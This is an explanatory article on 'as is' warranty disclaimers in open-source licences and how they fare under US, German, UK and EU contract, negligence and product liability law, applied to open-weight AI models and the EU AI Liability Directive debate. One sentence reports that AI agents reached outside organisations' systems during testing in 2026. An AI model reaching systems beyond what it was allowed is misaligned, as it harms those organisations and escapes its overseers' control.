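# "As is" disclaimers and open-source exemptions in AI liability law

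## What an "as is" clause says and which claims it has to meet

An "as is" clause is a passage in a software licence that disclaims all warranties and excludes the author's liability for damage. Nearly every licence for free and open-source software contains one. Such software has public source code, and anyone may use, study, change and redistribute it. Its authors mostly give it away, often to strangers, and since the 1980s they have relied on the clause to protect them from lawsuits over bugs.

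AI developers who post a model's code or trained parameters for anyone to download often attach one of these decades-old licences, including its disclaimer. Meanwhile, legislators have been writing rules for software and AI that apply regardless of the licence's terms. Some of those rules contain an exemption, which takes open-source software out of all or part of a law. Someone who releases AI software may therefore be protected by the disclaimer in the licence they chose, by a statutory exemption, or by both. In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

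### The licence texts

In *The MIT License, Line by Line*, the lawyer Mitchell (2016) calls the MIT licence the most popular open-source licence and counts 171 words in it. In the standard version (Open Source Initiative, *The MIT License*), the copyright holder lets anyone use, change and sell the software, as long as every copy carries the copyright notice and the licence text. Two sentences in capitals follow. The first provides the software "as is", with no warranty of any kind, express or implied. The second excludes the authors' liability for any claim, "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise".

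Readers tend to run the two sentences together, but they have different jobs. A warranty is a promise about quality. The supplier states an express warranty outright; an implied warranty is one that the law reads into a sale unless the seller validly disclaims it. Mitchell takes the main examples from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted in some version. A merchant who sells goods impliedly promises that they are merchantable, meaning of at least average quality and fit for their ordinary purposes. A seller who knows that the buyer is relying on them to supply something for a particular purpose impliedly promises that the goods suit it. The MIT text excludes both promises by name, along with "noninfringement", the promise that the goods do not infringe anyone else's intellectual property. (Mitchell places this last one outside the Code. The Government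 of Canada's *Open First Whitepaper* finds it in section 2-312, which is right.)

Suppose a free program for controlling a boiler contains an error, and the boiler floods a house. If the owner complains of a broken promise, the author can rely on the disclaimer of warranty to show that no promise was made. The disclaimer doesn't defeat a complaint of carelessness, because a careless person can owe damages without having promised anything. For that the author needs the second sentence, the exclusion of liability. It mentions tort, the general rules against harming others through carelessness or malice. This wording matters because, as Mitchell explains, courts read such exclusions narrowly and have sometimes let those that don't mention tort block only contract claims. Commercial licences often cap liability at a multiple of the past year's fees, while open-source licences set the cap at zero.

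The Open Source Initiative's *The 3-Clause BSD License* has the same two parts but a longer list of exclusions. The list covers kinds of loss (data, profits, interrupted business) and kinds of claim, including negligence and strict liability. Strict liability is a duty to pay for the harm a defective product causes, even if its maker was not careless. Whether an author can escape that duty through a licence depends on the law.

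The GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to use the same licence, originally gave a reason for its disclaimer. Section 9 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License, version 1* (1989) begins, "Because the program is licensed free of charge, there is no warranty", and places the entire risk, including the cost of repairs, on the user. Version 2 (1991) kept that reason, as SPDX's copy, *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*, shows. Version 3 (2007) dropped it. The copy of version 3 that GNU hosts lets a distributor charge any price or no price for a copy, so a disclaimer based on the absence of a price would have fitted badly. If version 3's disclaimer cannot take effect as written, courts are to apply the local law that comes closest to "an absolute waiver of all civil liability", so the waiver extends only as far as local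 law allows.

Both the GPL and SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) qualify their disclaimers with some form of the phrase "unless required by applicable law". The drafters thereby accept that mandatory legal rules, which no agreement can exclude, override the disclaimer. Apache's section 8 gives "deliberate and grossly negligent acts" as examples. The Mozilla Public License 2.0, which the Government of Canada uses as its example, makes a similar concession for death or personal injury that results from negligence. These concessions don't create liability, so a claimant must still find a rule of law that requires the author to pay. An author is no better off under the MIT or BSD licence, which have no such phrase, because mandatory law overrides those texts too.

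These licences allow anyone to offer their own warranty on the software. Since 1989 the GPL has let distributors offer warranty protection for a fee, and Cygnus Support, founded that same year, built a business on paid support for GNU tools. Under section 9 of Apache 2.0, a redistributor may sell a warranty only on its own behalf, and must indemnify the other contributors against (cover their losses from) claims that arise from it. If a hospital buys a warranted version from a vendor and sues a volunteer contributor over the vendor's promise, the vendor pays. If the hospital sues over the volunteer's own carelessness, the indemnity may not help, because it covers only claims that arise from the added warranty. Version 3 of the GPL makes a comparable indemnity optional, and authors may attach one to material they add.

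### Why authors wrote it

The reason given in the 1989 text is still the main argument for the disclaimer. A shop that sells a program can add the expected cost of claims to the price. If a million copies are in use and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a €100,000 loss, the expected bill is €100,000, which the seller can cover by charging ten cents more per copy. An author who charges nothing has no price to raise, and could not calculate the expected bill anyway, because it depends on how many copies exist, what people do with them and how much they stand to lose. The same few hundred lines may run in a student's homework and in an insulin pump. Mitchell's *The War on License Notices* describes copies spreading across the internet without the developer knowing that they exist.

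Mitchell reads the licence as a trade in which developers give up their right to sue users for infringement and users give up their right to sue developers over the standard warranties. The GPL's preamble also addresses reputation: if someone else modifies the program and passes it on, recipients should know that they do not have the original, so that nobody blames the first author for a later author's mistakes.

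The argument is much weaker for a company that publishes code to sell hosting, support or hardware. Such a company charges nothing for the copy, but it earns money from the release and can buy insurance. The licences use the same wording for corporations and volunteers, though a statute can treat them differently. In *a proposed change to the OSD*, a message to a mailing list on open-source licensing, Cowan (2002) wrote that some people there wanted the law to relieve those who give software away of all liability. Cowan added that the difficulty was making this true in every jurisdiction.

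### Four claims, and who can bring them

A licence is a private document between the author and whoever takes the software under it, but others can also make claims against the author.

- A contract claim belongs to a person who has an agreement with the author, and the clause may fail even against that person if the law forbids the disclaimer or if the user never agreed to it.
- A fault-based claim, for harm that the author caused by carelessness or intent and that the claimant must normally prove, is open to anyone who suffers the harm, including a bystander who never accepted a licence.
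- A strict liability claim is open to people whom a defective product harms, and a legislature that creates such a right can forbid producers to contract out of it.
- A regulator's fine comes from a public authority that is enforcing a legal duty, and no user can waive that duty on the authority's behalf.

The person injured by a piece of software may never have seen its disclaimer, as an example from Mitchell shows. A developer, Dana, releases software for electric vehicles under a licence with a disclaimer. Sam downloads it and reposts it on a hobbyists' forum without the licence. Harry installs Sam's copy in a golf cart, which drives into a wall and breaks Harry's leg. Mitchell thinks a court might find Dana not liable because she took steps to make sure that users would see her terms. It might instead hold Sam liable as a distributor, or hold Dana liable but let her recover the money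 from Sam, who broke the licence's condition that he pass the terms on. There is also some chance that it would simply hold Dana liable. Nearly all open-source licences require anyone who redistributes the code to include the notice, because a disclaimer is a poor defence against someone who never saw it.

If the cart hits a pedestrian, the notice gives no protection against the pedestrian's claim, because the pedestrian downloaded nothing from Dana or Sam. The longer licences, such as the GPL and Apache 2.0, reflect this limit by excluding liability "to you", the person who takes the software under the licence. The MIT exclusion has no such words and on its face covers everyone, but an author cannot extend a private agreement to strangers by omitting them.

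Even ordinary users may not have agreed to an "as is" clause. Version 3 of the GPL lets people receive and run a copy without accepting the licence, and they signal acceptance only by modifying the program or passing it on. Perens (2002), in *Legal soundness comes to open source distribution*, asked whether a simple disclaimer that requires no agreement is adequate. Rod Dixon replied that it probably was, but wondered why anyone would impose terms in a way that left both sides unsure whether they had agreed. Perens answered that Debian, a free operating system, then had some 8,000 packages, that a typical machine ran between 1,000 and 3,000 of them, and that nobody would click "I agree" that many times.

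### Open-source software and open-weight models

The drafters of these licences had programs in mind, but a trained AI model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training. A model often has billions of them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer may not have published the training data, and its licence may ban certain uses or users. A licence with such a ban is not an open-source licence, even if it includes an unaltered MIT disclaimer.

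Apache 2.0 and the GPL both define source as the preferred form for making modifications. For a program, that means the code programmers write, not the compiled file a machine runs. Model weights only partly fit this definition. Developers can change how a model behaves by training its weights further, but they need the training data and code to remove a bad batch of documents from the data or to learn where a fault came from. A company can therefore release weights under Apache 2.0 without releasing everything a programmer would expect from the word "source". Google hosts a copy of the licence, *Apache License 2.0* (2004), on its site for AI developers.

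The difference between code and weights matters little for an "as is" clause, because an author can attach the same two sentences to either. But it can decide the case when the author relies on an exemption, because the exemption protects only what the statute defines as open source.

An "as is" clause may be harder to enforce when it covers model weights. Version 3 of the GPL treats modifying or distributing a program as acceptance of the licence, because copyright law would otherwise forbid those acts. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, which are numbers that a training process produced. If it does not, a downloader may need no permission, and the author can no longer argue that whoever used the permission also accepted the disclaimer.

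A person who has released a model, or is about to, can take the remaining questions in this order. The first is whether the clause holds against the particular claimant, given who they are and what they agreed to. If it does not, or if the claimant is not a party to the licence, the second question is whether product liability law covers the release or exempts it. If the release is covered, the third is who pays, the original author or an integrator, meaning a manufacturer that built the model into its own product. The last is which regulatory duties remain, and it needs an answer even when nobody has been hurt.

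## Testing the disclaimer under contract and negligence law

Whether an "as is" clause defeats a claim depends on four points, which a lawyer would check in order: whether the author and the user have a contract, whether the law adds a warranty to it, whether the disclaimer is valid, and whether it binds the person suing. Without a contract, there is usually no implied warranty for the author to disclaim. But the author may also lose the exclusion of liability for negligence, because it depends on the user's agreement.

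### Is there a contract?

In US law, a contract requires agreement and consideration (something each side gives in exchange). Free downloads raise doubts about both. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court held that people who downloaded a free program had not agreed to terms they could find only by scrolling past the download button. Someone who never opened the licence file in a code repository could make the same argument. People who copy and redistribute the code will find it harder to claim they didn't know about the licence, because it is what permits them to copy the code.

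The people who write open-source licences disagree about whether they are contracts. According to Linux Journal's *Why We Still Oppose UCITA*, the GPL's author wants it treated purely as a copyright licence, while the drafters of many other open-source licences intend to form contracts. A pure copyright licence only grants permission. A user who exceeds that permission infringes the copyright, but one who stays within it has made no promises, including any promise not to sue. The software's author would then have to argue that the disclaimer was a warning and that the user knowingly took the risk, which is a weaker defence than an agreed exclusion of liability.

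The best-known US decision on open-source licences, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, concerned DecoderPro, a free program for setting up the chips that control model locomotives. Robert Jacobsen, who managed the project, accused Matthew Katzer's competing company of copying DecoderPro files without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes, all of which the project's Artistic License required. The trial court thought that Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract and refused an injunction. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit set this ruling aside in an opinion by Hochberg (2008). The licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, and under California law those words normally create a condition. A copier who ignores a condition has no permission and infringes the copyright. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to decide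 how likely Jacobsen was to win and whether he faced irreparable harm, according to SCL's *Open Source Enforceability Ruling* (2008).

In *Jacobsen*, an author sued a copier. Nobody in the case had been harmed by a bug, and the court did not rule on the licence's disclaimer, on implied warranties or on whether software counts as goods. The most useful passage for liability is Hochberg's statement that a lack of payment doesn't show a lack of economic consideration, because a free release can win market share, build a reputation and attract improvements from strangers. An author can cite this passage to argue that a free licence is a real contract and that the user is therefore bound by its exclusion of liability, while a claimant can cite it to argue that a company's free release was a business transaction rather than a gift.

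In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal court in California later went a little further on the contract point. It let the plaintiff, again the software's author, pursue a contract claim over a breach of the GPL, the license for its PDF-processing program Ghostscript.

### Does US law imply a warranty?

If there is a contract, the next step is to check whether it contains a promise about quality that needs disclaiming. Section 2-314 of the Uniform Commercial Code, as enacted in the Maine Legislature's *Implied warranty*, implies a promise of merchantability only if the seller is a merchant in goods of that kind. Under the official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version, someone who makes an isolated sale is not a merchant for this purpose. Section 2-106, in the Vermont General Assembly's *Definitions*, defines a sale as the passing of title "for a price".

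A volunteer who posts a model for free download seems to fail each part of this test. The volunteer charges no price, transfers no title to the underlying work, and may not be a merchant. Section 2-315, on fitness for a particular purpose, also requires a sale, but it covers sellers who aren't merchants. A freelance developer who has never sold software before may give this warranty by selling a hospital a copy of a model, if the developer knows the hospital is relying on their advice to choose one for reading X-rays.

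Software also may not be "goods" at all. The Code defines goods as movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods, and many courts have since applied Article 2, the Code's chapter on sales, to programs that customers pay for. Brennan (2000) argued the opposite in *Why Article 2 Cannot Apply To Software Transactions*, contrasting the sale of a thing with the licensing of software. Recent amendments don't settle the dispute. Vermont's version, in force since July 2025, defines a "hybrid transaction" as one that combines a sale of goods with, among other things, a licence of property other than goods. This definition fits a robot sold with a licensed model inside, but leaves open whether the model on its own could be goods.

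Someone who sells copies of free software is in a different legal position from its author. *The GPL Meets the UCC*, as summarised on AcaWiki, argues that a seller of GPL software may unknowingly promise that the software infringes nobody's rights, because a general phrase such as "as is" excludes promises about quality but not the warranty of title. The MIT licence avoids part of this problem by expressly disclaiming the warranty of noninfringement. The problem has some practical importance for AI models because courts are still deciding when developers may train on copyrighted works.

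Around 2000, US law reformers tried to resolve these uncertainties with a statute for software, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA). It would have read implied warranties into software licences. In *Bad Law*, the lawyer Rosen objected, as the 1989 GPL had, that free software has no price to cover the cost of warranties. Maryland, one of only two states to enact UCITA, responded with an amendment in 2001. The official summary of the General Assembly's *Maryland Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* describes an exemption from the warranty of merchantability for programs whose licence charges nothing for the source code or for the rights to copy, modify and distribute them. The amendment, as Rosen quotes it, also exempted these programs from the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose.

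The commissioners who wrote the uniform text then adopted a version that Rosen thought worse than nothing. It dropped the requirement of free source code, so a company could claim the exemption for a closed program that it gave away alongside paid products. It also withheld the exemption if the program came inside goods, or if the recipient was a consumer who didn't develop software. A volunteer who gave away a photo editor would have owed a warranty to such a consumer, but not to a programmer. Rosen saw this rule as a trap for authors, but it is easy to defend from the consumer's side, because someone who can't read source code can't check the program. EU legislators later also had to decide what counts as open source and whom an exemption should leave unprotected.

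The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential statements of the law, later made a softer attempt. It drew up principles for software contracts, which don't bind courts, with an implied warranty of no material hidden defects. In CIO's *New software contract principles prompt worries*, the lawyer Cem Kaner said that the final version went to great lengths to exclude open-source software provided free of charge. If a commercial product contained open-source components, judges would have to decide case by case how far the warranty extended. The idea behind the principles also appears in the official comments to section 2-314, under which even an occasional seller who owes no warranty of merchantability must disclose known material defects that the buyer can't see.

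### Is the disclaimer valid in the United States?

If a warranty does arise, section 2-316 sets out how to exclude it. In the version that appears in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-316*, the seller has two routes:

- The specific route requires wording that mentions merchantability and, if it is in writing, is conspicuous. An exclusion of fitness for a particular purpose must be both written and conspicuous.
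- The general route allows expressions such as "as is" or "with all faults", which exclude all implied warranties "unless the circumstances indicate otherwise".

The MIT text uses both methods, but its capitals may not be enough to make it conspicuous. Under the Code, a term is conspicuous if a reasonable person ought to have noticed it, and a buyer is unlikely to notice capitals in a file that the installer never displays. Section 2-316 doesn't expressly require "as is" wording to be conspicuous, but many courts do, according to the study text *Sales and Leases*. It adds that the wording may fail if the seller made a fraudulent misrepresentation, or if sellers in that trade customarily repair defects regardless of such language. These rules are meant to protect buyers from disclaimers they did not expect or bargain for, according to the official comment in LegalFix's *Section 28:2-316*.

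A developer's other statements can undo the disclaimer. Under section 2-316(1), a disclaimer has no effect to the extent that it can't reasonably be reconciled with an express warranty. If a company sells a model and states in the documentation that the model detects 99% of pedestrians in daylight, that statement can be an express warranty, and "as is" in the licence will not cancel it. A developer promises much less by presenting such a figure as a test result, along with the test conditions and known failures.

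Some US jurisdictions don't allow the disclaimer in consumer sales. The D.C. Council's *Limitation of exclusion or modification of warranties consumers* makes unenforceable any wording that excludes the implied warranties on consumer goods, and lets the merchant who has to pay recover from the manufacturer. Massachusetts has a similar rule. Ontario's Sale of Goods Act implies comparable warranties where software is sold, but the Government of Canada considers that the explicit exclusions in typical open-source licences override them.

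Section 2-719(3), on damages for personal injury, gives injured buyers only limited protection. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Contractual modification or limitation of remedy* allows a seller to exclude consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from the defect, unless the exclusion is unconscionable (grossly unfair). Courts presume that an exclusion is unconscionable when it covers personal injury from consumer goods, and in one Hawaii case the maker of a pacemaker failed to overcome this presumption. But according to the official comment, the seller can still disclaim the warranties themselves under section 2-316. Without a warranty, the injured buyer has no claim for breach of warranty, so the limit on excluding damages doesn't help. The section therefore matters most where a warranty has survived, for example because the disclaimer was hidden or the seller made an express promise.

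An author sued for negligence relies on the licence's exclusion of liability, and state law on such exclusions varies. Most states enforce a clear exclusion of liability for ordinary negligence between parties who agreed to it, but not for gross negligence. Louisiana's civil code voids any clause that excludes liability in advance for physical injury to the other party, and Virginia's courts also refuse to enforce such clauses. An exclusion can also fail because of its wording. In *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), New York's highest court let an injured parachute student sue although he had signed a release, because the release did not plainly cover the school's own negligence. The BSD and Apache licences include the word "negligence", but the MIT licence mentions only "tort", so an author who uses it has a weaker defence in a state that reads exclusions this strictly.

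### What European law does to the same clause

European legislatures start from the parties' unequal bargaining power. The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive (1993) covers terms that a business drafts in advance and a consumer can't negotiate. A term doesn't bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance against them. The first entry in the directive's list of potentially unfair terms is the exclusion of a supplier's liability for a consumer's death or injury. An open-source disclaimer comes from a template that no user negotiates, so it closely fits the directive's description of covered terms if a company offers it to a consumer. The directive doesn't apply when a hobbyist releases the code outside any trade or profession, or when the user is a business.

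Germany goes further, because its rules on standard terms apply to private individuals as well as businesses. Section 309 of the civil code (BGB) voids a standard term that excludes liability for death or injury caused by negligence, or for any other damage caused by gross negligence. The section applies directly in favour of consumers, and courts reach similar results for businesses through a general fairness test. German courts strike out an invalid exclusion and apply the statute, rather than narrowing the exclusion to what the law allows. They generally treat phrases such as "as far as the law permits" as too vague to save a clause, so the qualifying words in the GPL and Apache licences are unlikely to help in Germany.

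A German author may be little worse off without the clause. The Prototype Fund's *Verantwortung für Software und Inhalte*, guidance from a German funding programme for open-source projects, reports the prevailing legal opinion that providing such software free of charge is a gift. Under section 521 of the BGB, a donor is liable only for intent and gross negligence. Sections 523 and 524 add liability for defects that the donor fraudulently concealed. The guidance warns that the broader exclusions in the GPL may be void under standard-terms law, and advises authors to describe known faults when they publish. It adds that people who offer open-source software or related services commercially have no such general relief, and that their liability depends on the contract they make.

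The donor's milder standard can cover harm that a gift causes, as well as complaints about the gift itself. In a 1984 case about potato pulp that a manufacturer had given a farmer as cattle feed, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied section 521 to harm that the gift did to the farmer's other property, including under tort law. If courts applied this reasoning to software, a user harmed by a free model would have to prove gross negligence. It is uncertain whether courts would do so for a serious bodily injury, or for a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

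In the United Kingdom, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevent a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. This rule covers notices as well as contract terms, so it applies even if a licence is only a notice. A person doesn't accept the risk just by knowing of the exclusion or agreeing to it. For other losses, the exclusion must be reasonable or, against consumers, fair. Neither statute protects people against an author who acts outside any business or profession, but a university researcher who publishes a model as part of a paid job can't safely assume that they are acting outside one.

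The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019) entitles consumers to software that matches the contract and works as they can reasonably expect, and traders can't exclude these rights to the consumer's detriment. It applies if the consumer pays a price or provides personal data. It exempts software that a trader offers under a free and open-source licence if the consumer pays nothing and the trader uses any personal data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Software that costs nothing and collects no personal data is outside the directive anyway, so the exemption matters for programs that do collect it.

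Schöttle (2021), in *Software als digitales Produkt*, criticised Germany's version of this exclusion, in section 327 of the BGB, as too narrow in two ways. The first objection is that the MIT, BSD and Apache licences don't oblige anyone to disclose source code, so software under them may be "free" without being "open source" in the statute's sense. This reading seems too strict where the author has published the source, because the directive's preamble describes software whose source code is openly shared. But the objection is a real problem for an open-weight model released without its training code.

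Schöttle's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that open-source developers routinely collect data to improve what a program does, while the exclusion permits collection only for security, compatibility and interoperability. A company that gives away a model with a chat application and trains the next version on users' identifiable conversations would fall outside the exclusion and owe those consumers a working product. The directive leaves damages for injury to national law, so those consumers wouldn't automatically be entitled to them.

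### Negligence claims against an unpaid developer

A developer whose release falls within the open-source exemption in the new EU Product Liability Directive avoids strict liability under the directive but can still face a negligence claim. The directive expressly preserves claims under national law that rest on a ground other than the product's defectiveness, such as the developer's fault. In January 2026 Baker McKenzie described fault-based claims over AI as a matter for national tort law, since the EU has not harmonised them. Where the directive does apply, it forbids producers to exclude their liability by contract.

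Being unpaid is not a defence to negligence, but it can affect what a court considers reasonable. The claimant would normally have to prove four things.

The claimant must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care. American courts have let people who have no contract with the maker of a dangerous product sue it since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), and English courts since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). A duty is easiest to establish when the developer could foresee physical injury. Claims for purely financial loss often fail, because courts in both countries restrict them in negligence, and section 823 of the German BGB protects life, health and property but not wealth as such. These limits protect software authors a good deal, since most bugs waste time and money but don't injure anyone.

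The claimant must next show that the developer was careless. A bug does not prove this, because careful programmers also write bugs and every trained model makes some errors. The claimant would look for a warning that the developer ignored, such as a bug report, a failed test or a published account of the same fault. Under the American *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law, anyone who supplies an object for others to use, including a donor, is responsible for failing to warn of a danger that they know of and users are unlikely to notice. Courts may dispute whether a downloaded file is such an object. But American commercial law, German gift law and the software principles all treat a known, concealed defect more severely than an honest mistake, and courts will probably take the same approach when an unpaid author is sued for negligence.

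The claimant must also show that the carelessness caused the harm. Before the accident, a second developer may have trained the author's model further, a company may have built it into a device, and the device's owner may have ignored the manual. In Germany, the claimant may not have to prove fault. Since a 1968 decision about a contaminated poultry vaccine, courts there have required a manufacturer whose defective product caused harm to show that it was not at fault. They created this rule for manufacturers who control a production process, and a volunteer who posts code in their spare time could reasonably argue that it doesn't apply to them.

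The last element is the damage itself, which in an injury case is seldom the hard part.

Court decisions offer little guidance on how these rules apply to open-source authors. Proskauer's *Federal Circuit Says Open Source License Conditions Are Enforceable as Copyright Condition* (2008) remarked that so few opinions dealt with open-source licences that any one was of great interest. In a filing that his software project, JMRI, keeps online, Jacobsen's lawyers told the court that no appellate court had interpreted such a licence before. More cases have followed, but the prominent ones mostly concern authors enforcing their copyright, not injured people suing authors.

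In *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), the English Court of Appeal held that a company that had lost access to its bitcoin had an arguable case that the network's software developers owed it a duty to help. The claimant dropped the case in 2024, before a trial could decide whether they did. The shortage of rulings is weak evidence that the disclaimers work. They may have discouraged claims, but claims are also hard to prove, and few volunteers have enough money to be worth suing.

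### One accident, two claimants

Suppose Lena, a hobbyist, trains a small vision model that detects people in a robot mower's path. She publishes the weights free of charge under Apache 2.0, on a page where users must tick a box to accept the licence. Omar ticks it, downloads the model and installs it in his mower. The model often fails to recognise crouching people, and the mower injures Omar's hand while he is weeding.

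Because Omar ticked the box, Lena can show a contract more easily than most open-source authors could. In the United States he probably has no implied warranty, since he paid nothing and Lena is not a merchant. He would sue for negligence, but the licence expressly excludes liability for negligence. In most states the exclusion would probably defeat a claim of ordinary negligence, though not in Louisiana or Virginia. Elsewhere it might fail if Lena had received repeated reports of the fault and left the model up without a warning, because a court could call that gross negligence.

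In Germany the exclusion would be void as to Omar's injury. But if the court treats the release as a gift and follows the potato pulp case, he must still prove gross negligence, so the result for him is nearly the same. In England the statutory bar doesn't apply to a hobbyist, so Lena could rely on the exclusion if its wording is clear enough. If a company had released the model in the course of its business, the exclusion would not protect it against Omar's injury claim.

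Now suppose the mower injures Ruth, a neighbour who is crouching to pick up a ball. She has never heard of Lena and has no contract with her. Where American law extends a seller's or lessor's warranty to injured third parties, the disclaimer can apply to them too. For example, under the D.C. Council's *§ 28:2A-216*, an exclusion that is effective against the person who leased the goods is also effective against an injured third party who relies on the same warranty. But Ruth can sue in negligence without a warranty, and the licence doesn't bar that claim in any of these countries. In Germany she also has an advantage over Omar. Lena gave her nothing, so Lena can't invoke the milder standard for donors and is liable to Ruth for ordinary carelessness.

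Ruth's difficulty is proof, and it grows if Omar changed the model, for example by training it further on photographs of his own garden. If Lena's version missed 2 of every 100 crouching people, and Omar's misses those 2 and 8 more, Lena's original would have missed the person in only one in five of the cases where Omar's did. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject Ruth's claim against Lena on those figures alone, while her claim against Omar, who altered the model and ran the mower, would look strong. If the mower stored the image from its camera, Ruth's expert can get better evidence than these averages by downloading Lena's original weights and running them on that image. The expert can do this without the developer's help because the weights are open, whereas Ruth would have to ask the company for help if the model ran only on its servers.

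Lena's documentation could still help her as evidence in Ruth's case, though it wouldn't bar the claim. If Lena had written that the model misses crouching people and that nobody should rely on it near moving blades, a court might find that she took reasonable care and that Omar's decision to ignore the warning caused the injury. The words "as is" would help her much less, because they don't describe what is wrong with the model.

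### The AI Liability Directive and the attempt to revive it

The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people in Ruth's position. The directive would have left national law to decide when fault leads to liability, but changed how claimants prove it. Once a claimant had shown that the claim was plausible, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system (the AI Act's category for uses that could seriously affect safety or rights) to disclose evidence. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed a breach of the relevant duty of care unless the defendant proved otherwise.

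The other change was a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's breach caused the system's output. To rely on it, a claimant would have had to show that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output led to the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. Ruth might not have met this condition, since she can test the published weights. A claimant suing a company with a closed model would have had a better case for the presumption.

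Members of the European Parliament disagreed about the proposal from early on. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* describes a committee debate in which a Liberal member called it unnecessary, saying nobody knew of a case that existing law would not cover. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who was steering the proposal, replied that companies already faced 27 different liability laws and that it would help to combine them. A September 2024 study for Parliament recommended extending the rules to general-purpose AI and turning them into a regulation on software liability, according to the legislative history in the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Internal Market Committee, however, called the directive "premature and unnecessary", according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive,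 Citing Innovation Risks*. The committee complained that the Commission had relied on hypothetical scenarios, and feared that outside investors would fund lawsuits against small companies.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, attributes the withdrawal to a lack of agreement among stakeholders and to calls for simpler digital regulation. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that the decision was part of a work programme that promised lighter administrative burdens and more room for innovation. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would benefit only large technology companies. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025) argued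 that businesses as well as victims would lose, because they needed legal certainty. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told Euronews (2025) that the proposal was meant to protect people and small firms, not to bully companies.

It is questionable whether the directive would have burdened industry, since it would have required no changes to product design. Voss's adviser made this argument in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*, conceding that companies would probably need insurance but citing a Commission figure that 85% of products and services on the EU market already have it. That figure has little bearing on volunteers. A disclosure order means lost time and legal fees even when the defendant has done nothing wrong, and an unpaid author has no insurer to cover them.

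Some of the proposal's supporters also thought it was inadequate. A July 2025 Parliament study, summarised in Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*, concluded that neither the withdrawn directive nor the new Product Liability Directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI. It recommended a separate strict liability regime. In December 2025, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted against taking the Commission to court over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

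The argument returned in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had reached the systems of outside organisations during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of Parliament saw gaps in the law when companies' experiments harm others. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintained that the AI Act was sufficient.

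On 22 October 2026 the disagreement split the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that would also cover AI testing and development, and compared AI companies with the maker of an exploding phone charger, whom everyone expects to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Kokalari also argued that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors, and that Europe had to lead in building AI if it wanted to shape global rules. The centre-right was itself divided,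 as Voss called in the same debate for an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed the national governments. He said the Commission had supported the directive, but the Council, where those governments vote, was very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. But Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued earlier that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still have to prove fault and causation when a system acts autonomously.

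Benifei's objection is especially strong for open-source software. The Product Liability Directive spares claimants from proving fault, but it exempts some open-source releases. Someone injured by an exempt release must rely on a negligence claim against its author, which the withdrawn directive would have made easier to prove. The opponents' best reply is that the same rules would have exposed unpaid authors to disclosure orders. The Commission defended the withdrawal in the October debate, so if the mower had injured Ruth in an EU country, she would still have to prove Lena's fault under that country's rules.

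## Deciding whether a release falls under the EU Product Liability Directive

If Lena's vision model fell under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Ruth, the neighbour in the mower example, would not have to prove that Lena was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* of the European Parliament and of the Council (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for their defective products, and no licence can exclude that liability. But Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that is "developed or supplied outside the course of ...". Ruth's claim under the Directive therefore depends on whether this exemption covers Lena's release.

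The Directive's articles help little with this because they don't define software, open source or commercial activity. Most of the guidance is in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that EU legislators put before the articles to explain their aims. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't override an article. An author whose protection depends on a recital has a good argument, but a court might not accept it.

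### Was software a product under the 1985 directive?

The new directive replaces one from 1985, which defined a product as any movable thing, plus electricity. If faulty software made a car's brakes fail, the car was a defective product and the injured person could sue its manufacturer. It was unclear whether software obtained separately was a product. A program on a disc could count as a movable thing because of the disc, but a download of the same program came with no physical object. National laws added to the doubt, since Germany's act used a word for "thing" that the civil code limits to physical objects, and Austria's act expressly required a physical thing.

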